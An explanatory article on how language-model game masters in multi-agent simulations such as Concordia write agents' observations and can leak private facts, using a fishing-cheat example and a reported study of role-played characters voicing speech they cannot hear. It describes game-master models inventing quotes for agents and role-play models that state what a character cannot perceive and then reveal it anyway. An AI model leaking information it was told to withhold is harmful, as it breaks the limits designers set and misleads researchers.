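# How language-model game masters write agents' observations and leak private information

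## What a game master is, and who is supposed to know what

A simulated society is a computer model in which several artificial agents talk, trade, vote or quarrel in an invented setting. In recent versions, a large language model drives each agent. At each step, the program gives the model an *observation*, a text describing what the agent has just perceived, and the model returns a text describing what the agent does next. In many of these simulations, another language model, alone or combined with ordinary code, runs the rest of the world. Researchers call this component the game master. It tracks the state of the world, decides the result of each action, and writes each agent's observations.

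The game master has to hold more information than any agent is allowed to know. It can have one agent's plans and another's bribe in its memory while it writes to a third. If it tells one agent something that only another should know, the recipient acts on that information, and a researcher reading the results may credit the recipient with insight or trust that it never showed. No known study measures from end to end how often game masters leak information and what happens as a result. The evidence comes from related work on models that play characters with secrets, models that script every side of a conversation at once, and games with hidden roles. The background comes from papers that describe how simulators work and from the mathematical theory of games with hidden information, neither of which counts leaks.

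### From the war game to the simulated town

The role of game master is older than computers. In 1824 a Prussian officer, Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, showed his king a war game in which the players wrote orders and never touched the pieces. An umpire read the orders, moved the pieces, rolled dice for the casualties, and put on the map only the troops that both sides could see. He kept the positions of the others in his head. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and tables and leaving everything to the umpire's judgement. The umpire and the concealed information survived, and tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons* later made the umpire a storyteller as well. One participant invents the world, plays every character the players don't control, and describes to the players what their characters experience, often from behind a cardboard screen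 that hides notes and dice.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for building simulated societies, which borrows the role of game master. Older agent-based models reduced people to a few variables and simple rules, so a programmer could specify the result of every action in advance. Concordia's agents act in free English and can attempt anything, so a game master has to decide what happens, such as whether there are eggs when Alex tries to make breakfast.

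In Concordia, an agent describes what it intends to do, and the game master writes an *event statement*, a sentence describing what actually happened, and stores it in its own memory. The game master then sends observations to the agents concerned. It must keep the state of the world consistent, tell the agents the observable part of that state, decide the effects of their actions, and resolve conflicts when several act at once. Code can track quantities such as money or votes, so that an agent cannot spend what it does not have. The observations, actions and event statements are all plain English strings.

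To communicate "the observable state of the world", a game master must judge, for every agent and every event, what that agent can perceive.

### What researchers want from a game master

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), a later Concordia paper, sorts users by motive, using a scheme adapted from an essay on tabletop games. "Evaluationists" want to compare AI systems. They ran a contest in which agents faced unfamiliar mixed-motive scenarios, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. "Dramatists" want a good story. "Simulationists" want a model of real social processes that is faithful enough to learn from.

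Much of the work on cooperation and misconduct belongs to the last group. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt (2026)* casts agents as government institutions, including a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, and uses a separate model to score the transcripts for failures of integrity. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change (2026)* recreates social psychology experiments in Concordia, using a game master to keep the agents' free-text actions within the experimental procedure.

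Hidden information matters to all three kinds of user in different ways. A Dramatist may want characters to have unequal knowledge. Vezhnevets and colleagues, for example, suggest letting an antagonist know the third act while the protagonist stays unaware. An Evaluationist needs every contestant to see exactly what the rules allow, since an agent that receives a hint about its partner's plan will look like a better negotiator than it is. Leaks matter even more to a Simulationist studying corruption, because the subject of the study is a secret deal, which stops being secret if the game master mentions it to the wrong institution.

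The game master in the corruption study was designed to be strictly reactive so that it would not steer the results. It injected no corruption-related events, altered no decisions, and had no preferred outcome in its prompt. This addresses bias in what happens, but not which agents learn about it. A purely reactive game master can still include too much information in a message.

### Observations in games with hidden information

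*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) presents a library of games for machine learning research and describes a game by its *histories*. A history is the full sequence of actions since the start, including chance events such as the deal of the cards, and it represents the true state of the world. Players often cannot see all of it, so game theorists group together the histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. In chess each group contains a single history, which makes chess a game of perfect information. In poker a group contains one history for every hand the opponent might hold.

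Such a grouping records what a player cannot distinguish, but it leaves out how and when each player came to know things. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, object that the older model loses exactly this, and they put observations back in. They call their version a *factored-observation stochastic game*. One step of it runs as follows. The world is in a state $w$. The players who may act choose their actions, together $a$. The world moves, perhaps partly by chance, to a new state $w'$. An *observation function* $\mathcal{O}(w, a, w')$ then fixes what everybody perceives, and each player $i$ receives

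$$\mathcal{O}_i(w,a,w') = \big(\mathcal{O}_{\text{priv}(i)}(w,a,w'),\ \mathcal{O}_{\text{pub}}(w,a,w')\big).$$

The first part of each message is private to player $i$, and the second part is public, so every player gets the same one. In poker, your own card is in the private part and the bets are in the public part. A game is partially observable when players learn about the state only through these messages and the messages don't fully reveal it.

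A fact is public, in the sense of Kovařík and colleagues, when it reaches people in a way that makes it obviously common knowledge, as when somebody speaks aloud in a group or lays a card face up. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, so a fact can be known to everyone without being public. In their example, a friend would gladly pick you up from the airport. You know this, and the friend knows you would be pleased, but the two of you have never discussed it, so you should probably take a taxi. A fact can also be public to only part of the group, as in the card game Hanabi, and the model then needs a separate channel for each such subset.

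*Problems with the EFG formalism* (Kovarik and Lisy, 2019) describes observations as messages from a referee, which fits simulated societies well. At any moment, a player knows only that the true history is one of those that would have produced the same messages, given the player's own moves. Each new message can rule out some of these histories, and a message that contains too much information rules out too many.

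### A view computed by code, a view written in prose

The referee in OpenSpiel is a program. The library's documentation gives an example from Kuhn poker, a game with three cards (jack, queen, king) in which each player holds one card and either passes or bets. The first player gets the jack and passes, and the second gets the queen and bets. OpenSpiel represents the first player's view as "0pb" and the second's as "1pb". The digit stands for the player's own card, and the letters stand for the pass and the bet, which both players saw. Neither string includes the opponent's card, because the function that builds the strings never copies it in.

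A researcher can also choose what a view contains. In OpenSpiel, an object called the *observer* produces observations. It has separate settings for public information, private information (for example, that of a single player) and perfect recall, which means the view preserves the player's whole past instead of only the present position. A bug in the code shows the same wrong field every time, so an ordinary software test can catch it.

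A prose game master has no such list of fields. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds (2026)* describes the general form of a language model that imitates an environment. The model samples the next observation from a probability distribution conditioned on a description of the environment, the interaction history and the latest action. With a single agent, the history holds only what that agent has done and seen, so the only secrets at risk are those in the description. A game master for a society samples in the same way but draws on a record of what everyone did, so it must leave out of each observation whatever the agent receiving it should not know.

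Designers can mix the two methods. Concordia's game master is built from components that combine code with calls to a language model, and Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that a designer may leave it free or hold it close to hard-coded rules. Other designers use the prompt to limit what characters know. In *Memphis (2026)*, a simulated job in which an AI agent deals with workers, shops and a client, one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, plays everybody apart from the agent. Code tracks time and money, while the prompt includes the rule that workers know only what they have learned or can see. The model that has to follow this rule also has access to all the information the workers shouldn't have.

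A slip also does more harm in prose. Concordia adds each observation directly to the agent's long-term memory, where later decisions can draw on it. An excess sentence therefore becomes part of the agent's *observation stream*, the ordered record of all the observations it has received.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

In an invented example, three fishers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share a bay and agree that each will land 10 boxes of fish. Ben privately plans to land 16, and he secretly offers Chloe 3 boxes to keep quiet. On the day, Ana and Chloe land 10 boxes each and Ben lands 16. The harbour office posts the total, 36, which is all that Ana may learn about the others' catch. Concordia's designers, Vezhnevets and colleagues, had similar cases in mind and name the governance of a lobster fishery as a possible experiment.

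An *information structure* specifies which agent may know which fact, and from when. For the fishers it fits in a small table.

| Fact | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each will land 10 boxes | from the agreement | from the agreement | from the agreement |
| Ben plans to land 16 | never | from when he forms the plan | from the offer |
| Ben offers Chloe 3 boxes for her silence | never | from the offer | from the offer |
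| The total is 36 | from the posting | from the posting | from the posting |

Chloe's entry for the plan is a design choice. Ben's offer makes little sense unless he tells her what to keep quiet about, but another designer might have him make it without naming a figure. A *private fact* is one that the information structure withholds from at least one agent. The table has two, the plan and the offer. In the vocabulary of factored observations, the posted total is public, while the offer is public within the pair of Ben and Chloe and invisible to everyone else.

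The plan has no counterpart in Kuhn poker, where the program stores cards and bets but never receives what a player intends to do next. Concordia's agents act by describing their intentions in words, which go to the game master. A simulated society therefore needs an information structure that covers intentions as well as objects and events.

### What counts as a leak

A *leak* is an observation whose content depends on a private fact that its recipient is not allowed to know. For example, the table allows the game master to tell Ana that the harbour office has posted a total of 36 boxes. If the game master adds that Ben, who has brought in six more than he promised, will not meet her eye, Ana learns Ben's secret even though nobody in the simulated harbour told her.

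Testing whether Ana's observation depends on what Ben did requires holding the total of 36 fixed, because she is allowed to know it and it would have been 30 had Ben kept to 10. Suppose Chloe had overfished instead, landing 16 while Ben landed 10. The total would again be 36 and everything Ana may know would be the same, so her observation should be the same too. If the game master would have given the guilty look to Chloe instead of Ben, the text leaks. If it would have written about Ben's look in either case, the line may mislead Ana but it leaks nothing. Language models also sample their wording partly at random, so two runs of one scene will rarely match word for word. The test is therefore whether the private fact changes the probability of what the game master writes. The formal model can represent this, since Kovařík and colleagues allow a version in which the observation function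 returns a probability distribution.

Ana can work out a good deal without any leak. She knows that the three of them agreed on 30 boxes, that 36 came in, and that she landed 10 herself, so the other two landed 26 between them, six more than they should have. She cannot work out who broke the agreement, because 26 whole boxes can be split between Ben and Chloe in 27 ways, and her observations fit all of them. Kovarik and Lisy give a chess example of the same kind of inference. If Black knows that the white queen is on C4 and a black rook is on E4, the message "C4 to E4" is enough for Black to deduce that the queen has taken the rook. Deductions like these are part of the game. If Ana accuses Ben based only on the total, she is guessing, and being right would not prove that the game master told her anything. With only two fishers, the total would expose the cheat at once, and any fault would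 lie in the information structure.

Agents can also reveal their own private information. Suppose Ben boasts on the quay, within Ana's hearing, that sixteen boxes nearly sank him. The game master is right to pass on his words, because Ana could hear them. The boast may be a mistake by the model that drives Ben, or it may be the kind of behavior the researcher set out to study, but the game master did not cause it. Paraphrasing makes it harder to tell whether the agent or the game master revealed something. If Ben says only that it was a good day out there, and Ana reads that Ben is gloating over his extra boxes, the game master added the detail about the extra boxes. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of both what Ben said and what Ana received.

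## How the game master writes an observation, and where private facts get in

Concordia's papers and change history describe the software in enough detail to trace how a private fact could pass from the agent that holds it to an agent that should not receive it. Other researchers build simulations on the library, so a weakness in its design can spread to theirs. Most of the routes are possibilities that follow from how these systems work, and only a few match faults that developers have recorded.

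### One turn in Concordia

The 2023 version of Concordia, as Vezhnevets and colleagues describe it, keeps the state of the world in two places. One is an associative memory, a store of English sentences from which the program retrieves entries related to a query. The other is a set of *grounded variables*, quantities such as money, possessions or votes. The game master consists of *components*, modules that each hold a short text about one aspect of the world. A location component, for example, might hold "Alice is at the pub; Bob is at the gas station". When Ben's turn comes, the program makes these calls in order:

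1. Every component updates its text. Each one then produces a *partial state* for Ben, the portion of its text that Ben may have, and the game master sends him that portion as an observation. A location component would give Ben his own position and nobody else's.
2. The game master asks Ben what he does and receives his action as a string.
3. The components update in light of the attempted action, before the game master has decided whether it succeeds.
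4. The game master collects the full text of every component, works through a chain of intermediate questions, and writes the event statement.
5. The components update again, this time from the event statement. A component can now check whether other agents observed the event or felt its effects, and send those agents an observation.

The program then moves to the next agent in a random order. An agent can therefore receive text both before its own turn and after another agent's.

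Vezhnevets and colleagues condense the process into equations. The event statement comes from

$$e_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t),\, a_t\big). \tag{3}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action string that the agent submitted at step $t$, and $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the collection of all the components' texts at that moment. The function $f^e$ arranges those texts into a prompt. $p$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible texts, and the dot stands for the text. The sign $\sim$ means that the program draws one text at random from that distribution, and this text is the event statement $e_t$.

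The game master adds $e_t$ to its memory $\mathbf{m}_t$, and every component rewrites its text. With $k$ numbering the components,

$$z^{k}_{t+1} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^{k}(\mathbf{z}_t,\, \mathbf{m}_t)\big).$$

Each component has its own formatting function $f^k$, which can query the memory and read the other components' texts. In some components, ordinary code does this work without the model. The game master then writes what player $i$ perceives:

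$$\mathbf{o}^{i}_{t+1} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^{o}(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})\big). \tag{4}$$

The function $f^o$ formats the updated texts into a prompt for writing observations, and $\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1}$ is the set of strings that player $i$ receives. If the game master judges that a player did not observe the event, it sends that player nothing.

In the formal model of Kovařík and colleagues, every player has a separate observation function, $\mathcal{O}_i$. In equation 4, the index $i$ appears only on the left. The right side contains the formatted state of the whole world, which, as written, is the same for Ana and Ben. In practice, the prompt has to name the recipient, and partial states can limit what goes into it. But the equation doesn't require any limit, so a designer can follow it with an $f^o$ that passes on everything.

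If $f^o$ produces the same prompt for Ana in both versions of the day in which Ben and Chloe swap catches, her observation cannot leak who overfished, however badly the model follows instructions. If the prompts differ, they contain information about who overfished, and Ana stays ignorant only if the model leaves it out every time. Suppose, for illustration, that the model reveals the secret in one observation out of 50, independently each time. Over 20 days with one observation a day, Ana receives it at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33 percent.

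### Entities and engines

In their 2025 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues rebuilt the Concordia library on a pattern from video-game software. Agents and game masters are now both *entities*, named containers whose behavior comes entirely from the components attached to them. The software can make two main calls on an entity, *observe* and *act*. When it calls *act*, many context components each contribute text, and a single acting component combines the text into one output. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*, lists further changes. Version 2.0 makes clocks optional, replaces the older "factories" with ready-made configurations called prefabs, and lets users save a simulation partway through.

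Components can still mix code with calls to a language model. A designer might let code count the boxes of fish while the model describes the weather and the mood on the quay. The model can then reveal information that the code keeps separate, because the components pass their output to one another.

The redesign also moves the place where a designer limits what each player sees. In the 2023 library, every component of a game master had a method, `partial_state`, that took a player's name and returned that player's share of the component's state. The 2025 paper describes four functions that a component of either an agent or a game master may implement, which run before and after observing and before and after acting. None of them is defined to limit its output to what one recipient should see, so a designer has to build that restriction into a component or into the request. Otherwise the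 acting component may include Ben's plan when it writes to Ana.

Vezhnevets and colleagues separate the engineer, who writes components, from the designer, who assembles them into scenarios, often without writing component code. This makes experiments quick to set up, but a designer who picks a prefab game master also adopts its way of writing observations, possibly without reading the prompt. The relevant code is spread across separate folders for prefabs, components, the turn-taking loop, chains of intermediate questions and prompt-management tools, according to a copy of Concordia's README on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The README also warns that results depend on the choice of language model, and that some models play roles better than others. If a paper states only that it used Concordia, readers therefore can't tell what the agents were allowed to see.

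The *engine* is the loop that asks agents for actions and asks the game master to resolve them. Concordia now offers three.

A *sequential* engine runs one agent at a time, in an order that the designer fixes or the game master generates. This suits conversation but is riskier for decisions that agents should make without knowing each other's choices, because the world changes between turns. The 2023 library had this problem even in its "quasi-simultaneous" mode, in which players acted one after another while the game clock stood still. If Ben lands his boxes first, the components update after his turn, and the partial states that Ana receives before her turn may already reflect his catch. A random order spreads the advantage of acting later among the agents over many steps but does not remove it.

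A *simultaneous* engine lets all agents act in the same step, as when traders submit orders to a market. Ana therefore decides before Ben's choice can affect her observations. The game master still has to resolve all the actions, and may have all of them in one prompt when it writes each agent's observation.

An *asynchronous* engine lets agents act whenever they like, as people do on social media. The timing in an information structure is harder to enforce when agents work from different versions of the world. The 2023 paper described an option to run turns concurrently and warned that it often caused inconsistencies. A copy of Concordia's *Changelog* (2024) shows that version 1.8.0 removed the option, which was no longer used. The 2025 engines support concurrency again.

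### A motive inside the action

A private fact can enter the game master's records through the agent's description of its own action. The prompt that produces Ben's action combines his identity, his plan and his recent observations, so it includes his secret. If the program asks what Ben does in the next hour, the model may answer: "Ben lands 16 boxes instead of 10, trusting Chloe to keep quiet about it." A bystander could count the boxes but couldn't see that Ben is trusting Chloe. Equation 3 still uses the whole sentence as $a_t$, so his motive becomes part of the prompt for the event statement.

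Designers can narrow this opening in Concordia by having the game master request a choice from a list, or a number, instead of free text. If it asks how many boxes Ben lands and accepts only a number, the answer can't include a motive. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a Concordia study of theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others), agents choose their actions by answering multiple-choice questions. The designer can still write a motive into an option, as in "land 16 boxes and hide it from Ana". Restricting answers also limits free-text action, which is one of the main attractions of these simulations.

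Speech can also leak private thoughts, because an agent may continue past its line of dialogue: "It was a good day out there," says Ben, hoping that Ana will not count the crates. Ana should hear only the words in quotation marks. According to the *Changelog*, version 1.7.0 of Concordia prevents one type of agent from continuing past the end of a direct quote. The entry gives no reason for the change, but it keeps that type of agent from adding private thoughts after a quote.

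### A narrator who knows everything

The game master sees the full text of every component when it writes an event statement. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the harmless example "Alice went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle". For the fishers, a comparable sentence might read "Ben brought in 16 boxes, six over the agreed limit, while Chloe looked away as they had arranged." The game master has good reason to store this accurate account, since later events have to fit it. Nothing has leaked yet, because only the game master reads its own memory. But the sentence combines a public act with a private arrangement, so anyone who passes on the event has to separate the two first to keep the arrangement private.

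A designer could also deliberately have the game master record what it infers about each agent's beliefs and desires. These records would be useful for studying how agents understand one another, but the game master would then write every observation from a memory containing statements that no character could perceive. If the fishers' game master inferred that Ben wants more than his share, it could reveal his plan to Ana even if he had never put it into words. The inference could also be wrong, and Ana might then receive a confident account of something Ben never intended.

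The game master may also invent speech for an agent. Suppose Ben's action is only to greet Ana on the quay, and the game master adds that he says, "Sixteen boxes today!" The figure came from the game master's state, but in the log Ben appears to reveal it himself, so a researcher would probably blame the model that plays Ben. The *Changelog* for version 1.3.0, from May 2024, lists a change to stop the game master from inventing direct quotes, along with new functions that preserve what agents really said. An earlier release had already fixed a component that was garbling quotes of players' speech. These entries are among the closest things to a recorded fault in this area, although they don't record whether any invented quote revealed a secret.

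### One event for everyone

The simplest way to inform agents is to send all of them the same text. MIRAGE, a framework in which language models play murder-mystery games, shows all the information it generates to all participants. This is harmless if everything generated is said aloud in one room. But Ana would also see Ben's private offer to Chloe as soon as he made it.

A game master for a simulated game of *Dungeons & Dragons* can merge all the players' actions into a single event statement. On the harbour this would give something like "Ana lands her 10 boxes, Ben lands 16 and Chloe, who has been promised three of them, lands 10." Merging helps the game master resolve conflicts because it puts every action in one place. If the program then gives this statement to everyone as their observation, each agent learns what all the others did, including in secret. Even if the program writes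 separate observations, each one is based on a sentence that contains everyone's secrets.

Sharing is tempting partly because the alternative takes more computation. If $n$ agents each act once per step, a careful game master has to judge whether each of the other agents noticed each action, which makes $n(n-1)$ judgements per step. Three fishers need 6, and 25 agents need 600. Each judgement may take a call to the model, and every agent who noticed something then needs its own text.

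*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) simulates an economy in Concordia under several systems of government. It similarly adds a single component to the game master to cover every agent's inventory, skills, building, votes and taxes. This makes it easy to keep the accounts consistent. But a designer who reused the component to write observations would have to separate one agent's record from the rest each time, and a ballot that should be secret would be in the same text as the number of houses everyone can see.

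### Judging who noticed

Equation 4 comes with the condition that a player who did not observe the event receives nothing. A model can judge who observed it, but it can err in either direction. If it wrongly decides that Ana overheard Ben and Chloe's conversation, she learns about the offer. If it wrongly decides that she missed the posting of the total, nothing leaks, but the experiment is still distorted because Ana lacks the fact she needs to suspect anyone.

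A yes-or-no judgement about a whole event is also too coarse for many secrets, because an agent may be allowed to know some of the facts in an event but not the rest. Suppose Ana sees Ben and Chloe talking at the far end of the quay but cannot hear them. She noticed the event, so the correct answer is yes. But if the event statement reads "Ben offers Chloe three boxes for her silence", she may also learn what they said.

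Other components determine whom an action affects, rather than who perceives it. In *Doing Things with Words*, a component called Direct Effect Externality decides, after the environment has updated, whether the chosen actions affect one or more agents, and describes the effects. If Ben overfishes, for example, this affects Ana by leaving fewer fish in the bay. An accurate description of the effect on her might be that her nets come up light because Ben took more than he had agreed. She can perceive the light nets but not the cause, which a component that explains effects is likely to include.

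Code can determine who is present without a model. In the Concordia experiments of *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, each scene specifies its location, the side characters available and any events planned for that phase. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026), a design for game worlds run by a language model, determines who is present by distance. When a player walks into a tavern, for example, a program finds the characters whose perception radius covers the location, a barkeep and a guard, and builds a limited prompt from their records and the player's input. The model returns a story passage for the player and a structured list of proposed changes to the world. Code then checks that every change has the right format, that whoever proposed it has permission, and that the game's rules allow it.

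These checks protect the state of the world, but the model writes the story passage as free prose, with the guard's record in the same prompt. If that record included a secret order to arrest the player, the perception radius would not keep the order from affecting the description of the guard's face. The radius also treats a whisper and a shout from the same distance alike.

Ordinary code can also fail to show agents information the designers meant them to have. According to the *Changelog*, version 1.8.8 of Concordia fixed a bug in a payoff-calculating component that had kept some players from seeing outcomes on certain steps. The bug withheld information rather than leaking it. Version 1.4.0 had added a switch for player-specific views.

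### What memory brings back

The game master's memory holds everyone's events, and a search retrieves the most relevant ones. Suppose a component prepares Ana's next observation by searching the memory for what has happened with the catch. Ben's offer mentions boxes, the harbour and the day's landing, so it may be one of the closest matches. A similarity search doesn't check whether Ana was there. Unless each event is stored with a list of who may know it, Ben's offer goes into the prompt with the other results.

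Changes to the search can alter its results even when the scenario stays the same. In version 1.8.3, the developers stopped a component called AllSimilarMemories from weighting its results by recency or importance, and the *Changelog* warns that this may change the behavior of many agents. If a game master relied on a search like this, the same edit could move an old secret higher in the results or remove it from them.

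*ANIMASK* (2026), a system in which models play characters in simulated story worlds, uses one model to narrate and another to look up facts. The narrator, called the *worldkeeper*, sets up scenes, hands out turns, works out the consequences of each round and speaks for the minor characters. When it needs a fact, it asks the *archivist*, which has the complete source and must answer without revealing anything past a set point in the story. This keeps future plot events out of the worldkeeper's prompt as long as the archivist respects the limit. However, the archivist still reads everything, and its limit is a single point in time for the whole world. The fishers would each need a separate limit, since Chloe may know about the offer on a morning when Ana should not.

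Information from private scenes can also enter shared memory. Concordia allows a component to start a second game master and hand over control until the second one finishes, which suits a phone call or a private conversation. If Ben makes his offer by phone, the second game master handles the call, but the main one needs the outcome afterwards to keep Chloe's later behavior consistent. If the main game master stores a summary of the call in its general memory, the secret is available for every later observation, including Ana's.

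Since version 1.3.0, the components that collect an agent's observations filter out memories that other components wrote. Without that filter, one of Ana's own components could conclude that Ben probably cheated, and this suspicion could later appear among her observations. It would not be a leak, because the game master never told her this, but somebody reading her records would find it difficult to tell the suspicion from a leak.

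### Refusals that explain themselves

When an action conflicts with a grounded variable, Concordia's game master tells the agent that the action is invalid. The reason may involve another agent's hidden move.

Suppose the harbour shed has six spare crates, and Ben quietly takes them all for his extra fish. Later Ana goes to fetch one. If the game master replies "The shed is empty", she learns only what she could see for herself. If it replies "You cannot take a crate, because Ben took the last six this morning", she also learns who took the crates and how many. The longer answer is more helpful by ordinary standards, and a model asked to explain why an action failed is likely to write something similar. Ana would then learn what Ben did on a routine errand, without having suspected anything.

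The same thing can happen when the game master answers for another agent. Suppose Ana proposes to Chloe that they check one another's landings, and the game master resolves the proposal without asking the model that plays Chloe. The game master has to find a reason for Chloe to refuse, and the true one is that she promised Ben she would keep quiet. If Chloe's own model writes her answer, it can invent an excuse instead. Concordia 1.2.0 added an option for the game master to consider the agency of players who are not acting.

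### A leaky step, line by line

Several of these routes can combine in a single turn. In this invented trace, Ana and Chloe have already landed 10 boxes each, and Ben is the last to come in. The game master's relevant components are ordinary code that counts boxes and a language model that keeps a description of life at the harbour.

| Stage | Text | Private facts it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's action | Ben lands 16 boxes instead of 10, trusting Chloe to keep quiet for her three. | his plan and the offer |
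| Event statement, stored in memory | Ben brought in 16 boxes, six over the agreed limit, while Chloe looked away as they had arranged. | his plan and the offer |
| Catch component, full text | Ana 10, Ben 16, Chloe 10. Total 36. | who overfished |
| Harbour component, full text | The quay is uneasy. Ben's large catch has people talking, and Chloe is avoiding questions. | who overfished, and a trace of the offer |
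| Catch component, Ana's part | You landed 10 boxes. The office has posted a total of 36. | none |
| Harbour component, Ana's part | The quay is uneasy, and people are talking about the size of Ben's catch. | who overfished |

The code correctly reduced four numbers to the two that Ana is allowed to see. The model was also asked for only Ana's part, and it did leave out Chloe. But it leaked Ben's catch by presenting it as common gossip, though nobody in the simulation had talked about it. If Chloe had overfished instead, the gossip would presumably have been about her.

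Someone who reads only Ana's observations would see nothing odd, because people in harbors gossip. If Ana now accuses Ben, the transcript will look like a community enforcing its rules through reputation. A reader can find the fault only by comparing her observations with the other records, which contain no conversation that could have started the rumor.

Removing private facts from the earlier lines would not be enough to prevent a leak. If Ben's action had been "Ben lands 16 boxes", the game master could still have written that he was six over the limit, because it has access to the agreement. If the event statement had also left out the excess, the harbour component could still have compared the numbers, because components can read one another's texts. The designer can't delete the 16 from the game master's state either, because the harbour office needs it to post the right total.

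## How often models voice what a character cannot perceive

The closest measurement so far concerns role-played characters. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model speaking as a character uses facts from its input that the character could not have heard, seen or understood. The study is an October 2026 preprint with no known replication.

Much like a game master writing to Ana, a model playing a character has the whole scene in its prompt and has to write as if part of it were missing. But its output is the character's own words, so Zhang counts what characters say, not what agents receive.

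### A scene and its twin

Zhang built 480 short scenes from templates. In one, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal district. Its input contains a short character sheet and a JSON description of the scene. In the scene's only event, Alex says "The glove is in the church", and a field beside the sentence marks it as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks Mira what she has found out about the item and where it is.

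When Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), plays Mira, she says she heard Alex mention the glove in the church, although he wasn't talking to her. In the *twin scene*, a copy that differs only in the hidden fact, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and Mira reports a broom in the stairwell. The model always picked its most likely next word, so her answer changed because of the sentence she could not hear, not because of random variation.

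A program scores each reply with

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil}).$$

The target is the scene's own hidden fact, and the foil is the twin's. $I$ is 1 if the reply names at least the object or the place from the given fact, and 0 otherwise. *Net use* is the average of $D$ over many replies, in percentage points. Mira's two replies both name the target and neither names the foil, so this pair's net use is 100 points. If the model had guessed "probably the church" both times, the first reply would have scored 1 and the second −1, for a net use of zero. If 70 of 100 replies named the target and 4 named the foil, net use would be 66 points.

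A character who always said "I don't know" would also score zero. To detect this, Zhang ran control scenes in which the character can perceive the event, and measured *permitted use*, the share of replies that used it. When the flag is set to audible, Mira, played by Qwen3.5-9B, correctly reports the glove and the broom.

The scoring program matches 12 objects and 12 places, including synonyms. Two annotators checked it on 790 replies without seeing which model or condition had produced them. They agreed with the program on 773 of the 782 replies they could settle, and their labels changed net use by at most 2.8 points in any condition. An author labeled the larger of the two samples, so that check is somewhat less independent. The program counts only objects and places that a reply names, so it does not count an evasive answer or a suspicious tone.

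### Speech the character missed

In Study 1, the character stands near someone who is speaking, and a companion who missed the remark asks the character about it. The speech is either in a language the character doesn't know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English marked as inaudible in the scene. Zhang tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None had more than 40 billion parameters.

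Net use was 66.7 points for speech in an unknown language and 72.2 points for speech the character could not hear. All 11 models scored above 45 in both conditions. For example, Gemma-4-31B had its character report "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer" after speech that the scene marked as inaudible.

When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3 percent of replies hit the target, so the hidden sentence accounts for nearly all of the effect. Net use fell to 50 points in a present-day setting with original characters, which suggests that the game characters contributed to the effect but did not cause most of it. When replies had to name both the object and the place to count, net use was still 48 points for the unknown language and 55 for unheard speech.

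Net use depended a good deal on how the companion worded the question. In the unknown-language scenes, it was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next. In the last case, characters volunteered the hidden fact in about half of their replies, though the question didn't ask for it. This is the most relevant case for a simulated society, where other agents seldom ask for a secret outright.

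### Stating the boundary and crossing it

A model might misread the scene and conclude that the character heard everything. To test this, Zhang gave each model the same character sheet and scene in a separate call and asked, out of character, whether the character could hear or understand the speech. For unknown languages, 10 of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87 percent of scenes. In the scenes where the model answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly above the overall figure.

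Misreading the state explains a few results. In all 288 scenes, GLM-4.7-Flash answered that the character understood the speech, and its replies follow from that error. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the audibility flag, answering correctly only 34 and 54 percent of the time. The other models could correctly identify what the character was able to perceive and still have the character reveal more, sometimes doing both in a single reply: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying."

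Earlier work that Zhang cites found a similar gap with closed questions, where models could say what a character in a story knew but mispredicted what the character would do. A designer might check a game master by asking it whether Ana knows about Ben's offer, but this is the same kind of out-of-character test, and most of these models would pass it.

Net use also depended on how the scene indicated that the character couldn't understand the speech. At first the scene listed only the languages the character speaks, so the model had to infer that the character doesn't speak Japanese. A direct flag saying that the character did not understand the speech lowered net use by 21.6 points. A plain sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered it by 32.7 points, but net use for six of the 11 models was still between 39 and 69 points.

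It is hard to rank speech a character can't hear against speech in a language it doesn't know, because the result depends on how the scene is worded. When Zhang marked both with a flag and kept the scene's wording neutral, characters used unheard speech 27 points more than speech they couldn't understand. Describing the speech as inaudible in the scene's prose lowered its net use by 26 points. Characters then used it less than they used foreign speech in a scene that only listed their languages. To show that models leak one type of secret less than another, a test has to word both the same way.

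Larger models in the same family were not better at leaving out the hidden fact. Among the Qwen3.5 models, net use rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 13 points in the small E2B model to 70 at 12 billion, then fell to 46 at 31 billion. Very small models may score low only because they cannot pick the hidden fact out of the input.

### Hidden actions, private messages and later choices

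Study 2 extended the test to secrets unrelated to hearing or language. Zhang used two sets of 96 scenes. The second set had invented characters in invented communities, so that no model could draw on what it had read about them. The 11 open-weight models had these averages on the second set.

| What the character misses | What it can still perceive | Net use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech it cannot hear | nothing | 74.7 |
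| Speech in a language it doesn't know | someone speaking that language | 35.6 |
| An action it cannot see | someone apparently putting something away | 60.6 |
| A private message to someone else | someone sending a message | 72.0 |

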